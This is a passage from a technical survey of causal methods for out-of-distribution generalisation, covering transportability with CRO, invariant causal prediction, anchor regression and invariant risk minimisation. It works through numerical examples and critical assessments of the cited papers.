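In the paper's version, the target shares the mechanism for Y with source 1 and the mechanism for X with source 2. The rule "predict the opposite of X" is wrong for roughly 10% of people in source 1 and 5% in source 2. The paper's equations imply that 72% of people in source 1 have X = 1 and Y = 0, 18% have X = 0 and Y = 1, and about 5% are in each of the other two groups. These data are compatible with X having no effect on Y, with Y fixed at 0 for 77% of people and at 1 for 23%. In source 2, and therefore in the target, only 14% have X = 1. If all of them belong to the 23% whose Y is fixed at 1, then X and Y are equal for 91% of people in the target, and the rule is wrong for all of those people.

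The list of groups grows too quickly for larger problems, so Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a small neural network that also receives random noise. Networks for the same variable share weights wherever the mechanism is shared according to the diagram. Training fits the source models to the source data and adjusts the remaining weights of the target model to maximise the predictor's error. To reduce computation, the procedure, Neural-TR, first learns any part of the target distribution that transports directly and holds it fixed.

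A second procedure, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), uses these worst cases to train a better predictor. Neural-TR finds a target on which the current predictor does badly. CRO then adds data from that target to a collection and retrains the predictor to minimise its highest error across the collection. These steps repeat until new targets stop raising the error. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that with discrete variables and enough data, the final predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error, provided each search succeeds.

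That condition matters because a search that misses the worst model makes a predictor look safer than it is. In the ten-cause simulation, Neural-TR estimated a worst-case error of 90% for the rule that uses C and W, and CRO selected the rule based on Z, with a reported worst case of 5%. Under the simulation's equations, however, that rule's error can approach 10% if W almost always disagrees with Y. The gap is much larger in the two-variable problem, where the paper reports a worst case of 18% for predicting the opposite of X, although the 91% target above satisfies the same constraints.

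The experiment with images used Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are coloured red or green and the task is to tell whether the digit is at least five. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed only the choice of colour to change, so the joint distribution of image z and label y in the target is

P′(z, y) = P(y) · Σ P′(c | y) · P(z | c, y)

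where the sum runs over the two colours c. The only unknown is P′(c | y), the share of each colour for each label. An image generator trained on the sources supplied P(z | c, y).

The estimated worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for a method that minimises error on the worst source, and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source. Guessing would give 50%. CRO began with a random classifier. Its next classifier relied on colour, because colour and label were almost perfectly linked in the first worst-case target. The search then found a target in which the link was reversed. After training on both targets, the classifier used the shape of the digit, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images.

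Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because only CRO received the diagram. CRO also received colour as a separate, measured variable, so it did not have to identify which property of the image was unreliable. They say text and images are difficult to reason about in a causal framework, and consider their method suited to problems where people already know the structure.

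### Replacing measured variables with pretrained features

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) made an earlier attempt to apply the theory to raw images in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*. They argued that the association between images and labels is not transportable, but that the causal effect of the image on the label is invariant. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, return to the association and try to bound what it could be in the new setting.

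They assume one simple graph for every problem. A hidden variable U affects both the input X and the label Y, and X also affects Y. Their example is a set of panels whose members answer moral questions, with U standing for a member's values. Asked whether to test a risky drug on a volunteer, someone who judges acts by their outcomes may say yes, while someone who follows strict rules may say no. The mix of people differs between panels, and so does the kind of person likely to answer a given question. But people with the same values give the same answers on every panel. For environment s,

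P_s(y | x) = Σ P_s(u | x) · P(y | x, u)

where the sum runs over the values of U. The first factor, the abduction map, infers the hidden variable from the input and changes between environments. The second, the deduction map, predicts the label from both and is shared. Source data determine the sum but not the two factors, and different ways of splitting it imply different predictions for the target.

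To search over the possible splits, the method takes a vector of features w = φ(x) from a network whose weights are frozen. It assumes that both maps are simple functions of weighted sums of these features, with weights A_s for the abduction map in environment s and D for the deduction map. A "transplant" then moves a source example to the target, t:

w′ = w + L(A_sᵀ − A_tᵀ)w, where A_sᵀL = A_tᵀL = I and DᵀL = 0

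Under these conditions, the target's abduction map gives the same result for w′ as the source's map gave for w, and the deduction map's result does not change. The predicted label therefore stays the same, so a labelled source example becomes a labelled example from a possible target. CRO uses such examples to train the classifier against the worst target it can find.

The method therefore relies on the features encoding the hidden variable and its effect on the label in this linear way, rather than on measured variables. It also assumes that every transplanted vector matches an input that could occur in the new environment. Training can encourage this between pairs of sources, but nobody can check it for a target with no available inputs. The theorem that CRO finds the best worst-case classifier depends on both assumptions, and on unlimited source data and perfect searches.

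The hardest Colored MNIST test used the two usual sources for training and reversed the colours in the target, so that colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time. CRO reached 76.0% accuracy, about what a classifier can achieve from shape alone, while fourteen other methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. Its accuracy changed little with the assumed number of values of U, but collapsed when that number came close to the 128 available features. The result is impressive, but the change in colour fits the assumptions by design. The features also came from a small network trained on the source images, so the result gives little evidence about large pretrained models.

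The gains were much smaller on two collections of real images, where the features came from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs:

| Test | CRO | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colours reversed | 76.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 84.6% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| OfficeHome (65 kinds of everyday object) | 69.3% | 66.5% | 68.7% |

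CRO did slightly worse than ERM on PACS. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that drawing style changes how an outline relates to its category, so the deduction map is not really shared. On OfficeHome, CRO beat the best alternative by 0.6 points, but this lead is too small to mean much because CRO's scores varied by 0.7 to 1.7 points on the individual test environments.

They also checked whether their assumptions can all hold at once in practice. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 680 moral questions while prompted to adopt one of 27 sets of values, which produced 42,000 records for three simulated panels. Splitting the prediction into the two maps did not reduce accuracy on one panel and reduced it by about 5 percentage points on the others. Since the panels were built to share a deduction map, this shows that the method can recover such a structure but not that real data have it.

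### Transport through causal abstractions

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one, as a model of animals and lighting might summarise a model of pixels. The central requirement is consistency, which means that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

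Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, use causal abstraction theory to look for a single map that turns the source's distribution under each intervention into the target's. An exact map would transport every causal effect at once, but one may not exist even when many individual effects are transportable. Their method, TraCA, therefore learns an approximate map and uses the map's error to calculate an interval for each effect. This works for effects that have no transport formula, and even without any data from the target.

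The researcher supplies a limit on how far the mechanisms may have shifted, in place of target data. In simulations and on one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when this limit was large enough to cover the actual shift, though some were too wide to be informative. Stating the expected direction of the shift made the intervals several times narrower in cases where they were informative both with and without it, but a wrong guess about the direction would remove that benefit.

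Felekis and colleagues assume that the source and target have the same measured variables and the same known graph, so the method does not move between levels of detail, despite its name. They also assume that the researcher knows which mechanisms changed and, for their learning algorithm, that the equations are linear. The method therefore addresses missing target data but not the problem of pixels.

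Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, do change the level of detail. Their problem resembles the symptom count, because a summary can merge cases that behave differently. For example, the health effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 points depends on which kind of cholesterol rises. Most earlier definitions of abstraction excluded such summaries. Xia and Bareinboim define a "projected abstraction" that allows them, and prove a graphical criterion for when limited low-level data determine a high-level causal quantity. They report that the approach works on high-dimensional images. In that setting, the high-level variables are computed from pixels instead of measured directly, so any conclusion about them depends on having a suitable map from pixels to variables.

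## Finding the causes of an outcome by testing which regressions stay the same

A selection diagram shows which features have a stable relation to the label, but someone has to draw it first. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) needs no diagram and instead uses data from several environments to look for sets of measured variables that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced ICP to find an outcome's direct causes while limiting the chance of naming a variable that isn't one.

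The central assumption is that no environment changes the mechanism of the outcome Y. In the linear version, every environment shares the equation

Y = μ + Σ γⱼXⱼ + ε

where the sum runs over the direct causes of Y. The noise ε is independent of those causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The other variables can have any distribution, and even the arrows between them may change. In terms of selection diagrams, S nodes may point anywhere except at Y, and the researcher doesn't need to know where they point. Environments can be experiments, places or dates, but the researcher must not sort the data by Y or by anything Y affects. Grouping patients by whether they later needed intensive care, for example, would break the assumption if Y is the severity of their illness.

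### The procedure

ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one, regress Y on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment.
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ once more, with Y = X₁ + N(0, 1) and X₂ = Y + N(0, 1), where N(0, 1) is normal noise with variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so the variance of Y is 2 and then 5. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions look like this:

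| Predictors of Y | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | reject |
| X₁ | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | accept |
| X₂ | slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | slope 5/6, residual variance 5/6 | reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | slopes ½ and ½, residual variance ½ | slopes ½ and ½, residual variance ½ | accept |

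As before, the slope on X₂ alone changes with the spread of Y. Adding X₁ to the regression keeps the slope constant, because the spread of X₁ no longer matters once X₁ is known. The accepted sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection is {X₁}, the true cause.

Suppose the noise in X₂ also varies, with variance 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. The slopes of the two-variable regression change to ¾ on X₁ and ¼ on X₂ in the second environment, so the test rejects {X₁, X₂} and only {X₁} remains. But if the noise in X₂ were the only difference, Y would have the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set would pass and ICP would identify no causes. As Peters and colleagues point out, interventions on the effects of Y can only rule those variables out as causes.

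Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives two conditions on the environments. Under these conditions, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of Y and none of Y's descendants (the variables Y affects, directly or indirectly). The direct causes are then the unique smallest invariant set. The example fits this description only after the noise in X₂ starts to vary.

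### Why false causes rarely get through

Call the set of direct causes S* and the reported set Ŝ. If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ cannot contain anything outside it. Therefore

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α

The second inequality holds because a valid test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. ICP may test thousands of subsets, but it needs no correction for their number because the guarantee depends only on accepting the true set of causes. Wrongly accepting another set can remove variables from the set ICP reports but cannot add any.

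In 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. ICP's caution also meant that it was less often the best at recovering the exact set of causes. It was best in 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

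Some causes are missed because of the choice of test. Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The slower one fits a regression on all environments but one and checks its predictions on the one left out. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals between environments. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example where the faster test fails. X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. From one environment to the other, the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the copying noise falls from 4 to 1, so the slope of Y on X₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But the pooled slope of 0.5 leaves residuals with a variance of 2.25 in both environments. The faster test therefore accepts {X₂} as well as {X₁}, and their intersection is empty.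 The slower test would detect the change in slope, because a slope fitted in either environment has twice the error variance in the other.

### When the causes are the safest predictors

Direct causes matter for OOD generalisation because regressing Y on them minimises the worst-case mean squared error when the target can be any environment in which Y has its usual distribution given those causes. The regression's error is σ², the variance of the noise in Y, in every such environment. In one of these environments, all the other variables are set at random. They carry no information about Y there, so no predictor can have an error below σ². Every predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least σ².

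The argument uses only the stability of Y given the chosen set, so it works for any invariant set. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove this general result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. In the first version of the example, {X₁, X₂} was also invariant. If it stays invariant in the target, the two-variable rule is the safest choice, with half the error of the rule Y = X₁. Training data can show that a set was invariant across the sources, but not that it will be invariant in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen environment without an assumption of this kind.

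A rule that uses every variable can also be more accurate when the invariance breaks only slightly. The two-variable rule predicts Y as (X₁ + X₂)/2. If the noise in X₂ has variance τ² in the target, this rule's error is (1 + τ²)/4, while the error of the rule Y = X₁ is always 1. The two-variable rule is therefore more accurate when τ² is below 3.

Predicting Y from its direct causes can also improve average performance across environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model in which the strength of Y's influence on one of its effects varies at random between environments. If that strength averages zero, regression on the direct causes predicts better than pooled regression, both on average over new environments and in the worst case. If the average isn't zero, regression on the direct causes predicts better once the strength varies enough.

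### Anchor regression

Most real shifts are neither absent nor unlimited. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for the cases in between. An anchor is a variable that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects, such as a label for the environment. With environment labels as anchors, the method picks the coefficients b that minimise

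(average variance of the residuals within environments) + γ · (average squared mean residual of each environment)

where a residual is Y − bX. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on making the average error the same in every environment. As γ grows without limit, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, a standard technique in economics that uses only the variation in X due to the anchor. It recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through X and has no link to hidden causes of Y.

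In one of their examples, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and a hidden variable H affects both X and Y:

- X := A + H + N(0, 1)
- Y := X + 2H + N(0, 1)

H is standard normal. The best slope for a given γ works out as (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This is 1.67 for ordinary regression, 1.29 at γ = 5, and 1, the causal effect, in the limit. In the target, the anchor's contribution to X is replaced by a fixed shift t. The equations imply these mean squared errors:

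| Shift t in the target | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal slope predicts poorly without a shift because it does not use the information X contains about H. It predicts better than ordinary regression once the shift exceeds 2, and better than anchor regression once the shift exceeds about 3.5.

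Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts that act in the same directions as the anchor did in training and are up to √γ times as strong. In the example, γ = 5 gives the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts up to about 2.24. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to hospital data on the assumption that new hospitals will differ in ways similar to how the training hospitals differ, but perhaps more strongly.

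The penalty depends only on differences in means. In the two-environment example for ICP, every variable has mean zero in both environments and only the variances change. The penalty would therefore be zero, and anchor regression with environment labels would return ordinary least squares at every γ, although ICP finds the cause.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show a case where the environment acts on the hidden variable H instead of on X. Ordinary regression and anchor regression at γ = 5 then both predict better than the causal slope at every strength of shift, because they use X partly as a proxy for H and so capture some of the shift. The worst-case argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Y keeps its distribution given its measured causes, and a shift in H changes that distribution.

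### Environments that differ too little

With only one environment, ICP finds no causes even with unlimited data, because the empty set is trivially invariant. With several environments, the answer depends on what changed between them. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the intersection as often conservative for this reason. Adding environments never shrinks the set of causes that ICP could find with unlimited data, and merging them never enlarges it.

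Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify every direct cause in a linear model with normal noise if, for each variable other than Y, some environment contains an intervention on that variable alone that changes its mean or variance. A single extra environment is also enough if it disturbs the noise of all those variables at once. In some graphs, one intervention on the right cause is enough. These conditions are sufficient, but a researcher who only collects data from two hospitals cannot arrange them.

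A partial set of causes can also be useless for prediction. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which X₁ and X₃ cause Y, and X₂ causes X₃. There are three environments, one with no changes, one that changes X₁ and one that changes X₂. Since the link from X₂ to X₃ never changes, X₂ can replace X₃ in the regression, and both {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₃} are invariant. ICP returns their intersection, {X₁}. X₁ is a true cause, but a regression on X₁ alone is not invariant, because its residuals include the effect of X₃, which varies with X₂. Someone who wants an invariant predictor has to choose one of the larger sets, and risks including a variable that does not directly cause Y.

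### Hidden common causes

The anchor example also shows that a hidden common cause can make ICP reject every set of predictors. Within either environment, the regression of Y on X has a slope of 2 instead of 1, because X carries information about H. The intercept is −1 when A = 1 and +1 when A = −1, so ICP rejects {X}, the true cause. It also rejects the empty set, because the mean of Y differs between the environments.

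Researchers disagree about what to report when the test rejects every set. Peters and colleagues report no causes. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) follows the mathematical convention that an intersection of no sets contains everything, which would mean reporting every variable as a cause. Under ICP's assumptions the difference hardly matters, because the test rejects all sets with probability at most α. When it does reject them all, it is more sensible to conclude that an assumption has failed. When Peters and colleagues applied ICP to yeast genes, they made a prediction for a gene only if at least one set fitted reasonably well.

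They also describe a test that allows hidden common causes, as long as the environments do not act on them. It searches for coefficients γ that give Y − γX the same distribution in every environment, and the residual need not be independent of X. In the example, γ = 1 works because the residual is then 2H plus noise in both environments. The guarantee against false causes still holds, but ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients, and searching a grid for them takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) addresses the same problem and recovers direct causes in examples with certain hidden structures.

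Violations do not always lead to serious mistakes. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, if a wrong set passes the test, so does a set of only direct or indirect causes of Y. The variables the method reports would then probably include no effects of Y, which are the variables most likely to mislead a predictor.

### The cost of the search

With p measured variables there are 2^p subsets, which is about a billion for p = 30. ICP can stop early if the sets accepted so far share no variable, but to report a cause it generally has to test every subset. The yeast data covered 6,170 genes, so for each gene Peters and colleagues first used a prediction algorithm to select ten candidate causes, then tested only the 176 sets of up to three candidates. If the selection step keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the final guarantee weakens from 1 − α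 to 1 − 2α.

Zhang and colleagues solve an optimisation problem for each variable instead of listing subsets. To decide whether Xⱼ is a cause, their method searches for the most nearly invariant set that leaves Xⱼ out. If the regression on even that set clearly varies between environments, every invariant set must contain Xⱼ. The solver can rule out whole groups of subsets at once and prove that its answer is the best. In simulations with ten variables, the method found more true causes than ICP while controlling false ones. The solver's running time rises quickly with p, so for larger problems Zhang and colleagues use a faster search that usually finds good answers but cannot prove that they are the best.

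*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody has found a fast method that always works. It proves that, even with only two environments, linear relations and unlimited data, it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

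Gu and colleagues prove this by translating 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about regressions. A 3SAT formula consists of m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Each clause has three terms and so eight possible combinations of values, seven of which make it true. The proof uses one variable for each of these 7m combinations, plus one extra. In the first environment, all the variables are uncorrelated, and every coefficient equals 1 whichever set of variables the regression includes. In the second, two variables are correlated if their combinations contradict each other, for instance because a is true in one and false in the other. There, the coefficients equal 1 only for a set that contains the extra variable and exactly one combination per clause, with no contradictions. Such a set describes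 an assignment that satisfies the formula, so an invariant set exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

The problem stays hard even if there is at most one non-trivial invariant set, if each variable is correlated with only a few others, or if an approximate answer is enough. Gu and colleagues contrast this with the search for a small set of good predictors, where fast approximations have a reasonable guaranteed error. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real datasets may be much easier than ones constructed to encode logic problems. The result also doesn't apply to methods that assume more, such as anchor regression, which takes a single least-squares fit. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) imposes the same condition on coefficients if the features are a subset of the measured variables and the loss is squared error.

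Gu and colleagues propose a workaround that limits the search to small sets. It minimises

(average squared error over the environments) + γ · Σ wⱼ|βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of Xⱼ and wⱼ is a penalty weight calculated in advance. To obtain wⱼ, the method takes every set of at most k variables that includes Xⱼ and measures how much the best linear prediction from that set varies between environments. The smallest of these variations is wⱼ. In the two-environment example with k = 1, X₁ has a weight of zero because its slope never changes, and X₂ has a positive weight. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ rises, it shrinks the coefficients of unstable variables, and with a large enough γ only the causal solution remains.

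That last step requires two conditions. Each direct cause must belong to an invariant set of at most k variables, which is true for k = 1 if the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Any set that includes a variable correlated with the noise in Y, such as an effect of Y, must also have coefficients that differ between environments. The 3SAT construction violates the first condition when k is small, because its invariant sets all have m + 1 members and testing smaller sets gives no information about them.

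Gu and colleagues tried the method with k = 2 on the daily returns of two property stocks, using 199 predictors taken from the returns of 100 companies. This required 19,900 small regressions per environment instead of 2¹⁹⁹. They trained on two periods of 100 days and tested on four later ones. In the worst test period, the method explained 13% of the variation in one stock and 5% in the other, on average over repeated runs. For both stocks, anchor regression did worse than predicting a return of zero.

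## Learning invariant features with invariant risk minimisation

ICP can only choose among measured variables, and pixels are poor candidates for causes. It would also have too many subsets to test, since for a camera-trap image with 268,203 values, the number of subsets is about 80,000 digits long. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn, from the raw input, features that have the same relation to the label in every environment.

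### Invariant representations

A representation Φ turns an input X into features Φ(X), and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, w(Φ(X)). In a neural network, w can be the last layer and Φ everything before it. A representation is invariant, in the sense IRM needs, if a single classifier has the lowest possible error on top of it in every environment at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for regression and classification, the best prediction is the average label given the features. The definition then amounts to requiring that

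E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for every feature value h that the environments share. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's cow pictures and 90% of another's. A representation that keeps only the background will probably fail, because green is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other. A representation that keeps the animal's shape can pass.

ICP requires the whole distribution of the residuals to match across environments, whereas IRM requires only the average label to match. IRM therefore allows the noise in Y to be larger in some environments than in others.

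Invariance alone is not enough, since a representation that ignores the image can also be invariant if cows are equally common everywhere. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Here w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w", and the sum runs over the training environments. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation.

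### The chain example

In the earlier chain of exposure, illness and thermometer, suppose the noise in X₁ and Y has variance v, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. A regression on X₁ alone always has a coefficient of 1. A regression on both variables has coefficients 1/(v + 1) and v/(v + 1), which change from 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment to 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. So no single classifier is best in both environments if the features include both variables. If Φ keeps X₁ and drops X₂, one classifier is best in both, and IRM returns the rule Y = X₁.

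Arjovsky and colleagues use the example to show how four older approaches fail to find this rule. One of them, ERM, pools the data from both environments. All the averages in the regression formula are linear in v, so pooling equal amounts of data gives the same coefficients as a single environment with v = 15, which are 0.06 and 0.94.

Minimising the worst training error hardly changes this. The error of a linear rule never falls as v rises, so the environment with v = 20 always has the largest error, and the method returns the regression for that environment. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's error so that a noisy environment does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, all these versions are equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the training errors. In the chain, every such weighting gives the thermometer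 a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95.

| Method | Coefficients on X₁ and X₂ | Error at v = 10 | Error at v = 20 | Error at v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 and 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Lowest worst training error | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Invariant rule | 1 and 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |

The last column shows a new environment in which exposure and illness both vary much less than the thermometer's noise, so the reading poorly predicts the severity of the illness. The invariant rule is about nine times as accurate there, although it was much less accurate in training.

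A third approach, common in domain adaptation, looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment. But the variance of X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so this approach rejects X₁, the cause, along with every other nonzero linear combination of X₁ and X₂. Matching distributions can also hurt accuracy when the labels shift. Suppose half the source cases are positive but 90% of the target cases are. Features with matching distributions force the classifier to call half the target cases positive, so it can be right at most 60% of the time. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which seems to be a mistake.) Ordinary training on the source might have transferred well.

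ICP, the last of the four, rejects {X₁} because the residuals of Y = X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rejects every other set.

### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving the IRM problem directly would be slow, because after every change to Φ the best classifier for each environment would have to be found again. IRMv1 is a version that ordinary gradient descent can handle. Its derivation begins by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

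Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from being the best classifier in environment e, and λ sets how much this counts against accuracy.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for e. The chain shows why it is a bad one. Let the features be (x₁, c·x₂) and fix w = (1, 0), so that c controls how much of the thermometer reading gets into the representation. The right answer is c = 0. For any other c, however small, least squares can undo the scaling by dividing a coefficient by c, and the best classifier is

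(1/(v + 1), v/((v + 1)c))

At v = 10, its squared distance from w is 0.83 · (1 + 1/c²). This is 1.65 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1, but zero at exactly c = 0. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore move c away from the right answer.

The trouble comes from a matrix inverse in the least-squares formula, which says that the best classifier is E[ΦᵀΦ]⁻¹E[ΦᵀY]. Multiplying through by E[ΦᵀΦ] removes the inverse and gives a better penalty:

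D = ‖E[ΦᵀΦ]w − E[ΦᵀY]‖²

It is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the chain it equals c²v², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Training can still lower the penalty without changing the predictions. For example, dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 reduces the penalty by a factor of a million. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w. In principle, this does not restrict the possible predictors, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

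For linear models they prove that w can even be a single number, 1, with Φ(X) now standing for the prediction itself. A linear predictor with coefficients b is then invariant if and only if

b · ∇R^e(b) = 0 in every environment

where ∇R^e(b) is the gradient of the error. In other words, no environment's error would fall if all the predictions became slightly larger or slightly smaller. The same test can be written for any convex loss as a derivative with respect to w, which gives IRMv1:

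minimise over Φ: Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

In practice, the method estimates the derivative from small batches of data. Squaring one noisy estimate would overestimate the penalty on average, so the method multiplies estimates from two separate batches.

With squared error, the derivative is twice the average of prediction × (prediction − Y). For the ERM rule in the chain, it is +0.59 at v = 10 and −0.59 at v = 20, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. The only linear rules that make both derivatives zero are Y = X₁ and the rule that always predicts zero. Y = X₁ has the smaller error term, so two environments are enough here.

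But λ has to be large. The ERM rule's errors add up to 1.9, against 30 for Y = X₁, and its total penalty is 0.69. IRMv1 therefore gives the ERM rule a lower objective than the invariant one until λ exceeds about 41. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a similar chain weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. A large λ creates another problem, because the useless zero rule also incurs no penalty. The objective isn't convex either, so gradient descent can reach different solutions depending on where it starts.

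Using a fixed linear classifier is a further compromise, because the penalty can miss predictors that are not invariant. A representation that maps everything to zero incurs no penalty even if the average of Y is not zero, and only the error term rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other predictors that are not invariant could have both a low penalty and low error.

### What the linear theorem guarantees

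Low error and invariance in the training environments are useful only if the invariance extends to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting. They assume that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε

where Z₁ is a set of latent causes and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of them. The input X is a linear mixture of Z₁ and other latent variables Z₂, which may be correlated with ε, and some linear map recovers Z₁ from X. The theorem does not need normal noise, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention. It also covers inputs in which causes and spurious features are mixed together, which is closer to the situation with pixels than anything ICP can handle.

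Suppose Φ is a linear representation of rank r in d dimensions, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input. The theorem says that if more than

d − r + d/r

training environments are available, and they differ enough from one another, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments.

The proof counts directions. Let b be the coefficients of the whole predictor, and let γ now stand for the causal coefficients applied to X. If the classifier is optimal in environment e, then Φ must map the vector

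E[XᵀX](b − γ) − E[Xᵀε]

to zero. There is one such vector per environment. A representation of rank r can map only d − r independent directions to zero, so if the vectors span more directions than that, b must equal γ.

With d = 100, the formula gives 199 environments at rank r = 1, 100 at rank 10 and 52 at rank 50. Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging, because representations of higher rank also keep more information. But the rank can't be too high, because Φ has to discard the spurious directions. For a linear representation of the 268,203 values in an image, keeping half the directions would still require about 134,000 environments.

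The condition that environments "differ enough" fails only for a measure-zero set of covariance matrices, so randomly drawn matrices would almost surely satisfy it. But real environments are not random draws, and two hospitals, for example, may differ in only a few respects.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem's count of required environments pessimistic, and their simulations support this view. With 20 input variables and three environments, far fewer than the theorem requires, IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions of the problem, including versions with hidden confounders and scrambled inputs. Two environments were also enough in their test on coloured handwritten digits.

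They had no such theorem for nonlinear representations. They hoped to show that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but could not state a suitable condition and prove that it almost always holds. IRM therefore had no guarantee for neural networks, the case that motivates learning features.

### Other objectives with the same aim

Several later methods keep the structure of IRMv1, accuracy plus a penalty, but measure invariance differently. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx, which penalises differences between the errors themselves:

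Σ R^e + β · (variance of the R^e across environments)

The reasoning is that a predictor that relies on a spurious feature will do better where the feature is more reliable. The paper proves that equal errors can be enough to identify causes. In a linear model, suppose experimenters set each input variable to three different values in turn. If a predictor has the same squared error in all these environments, its coefficients must be the causal ones. With any other coefficients, the error would be a quadratic function of the value some input is set to, and a quadratic can't take the same value at three points.

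V-REx can also help under covariate shift, which IRM is not designed to address. However, it penalises differences in error between environments even when they come from unavoidable noise. In the chain, the rule Y = X₁ has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily, while the rule Y = X₂ has an error of exactly 1 in both environments. As β grows, V-REx therefore comes to rely on the thermometer alone. Consistent with this, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that a large β leads to the lowest error that can be made equal across environments, if one exists. The chain shows that the predictor with this error need not be causal.

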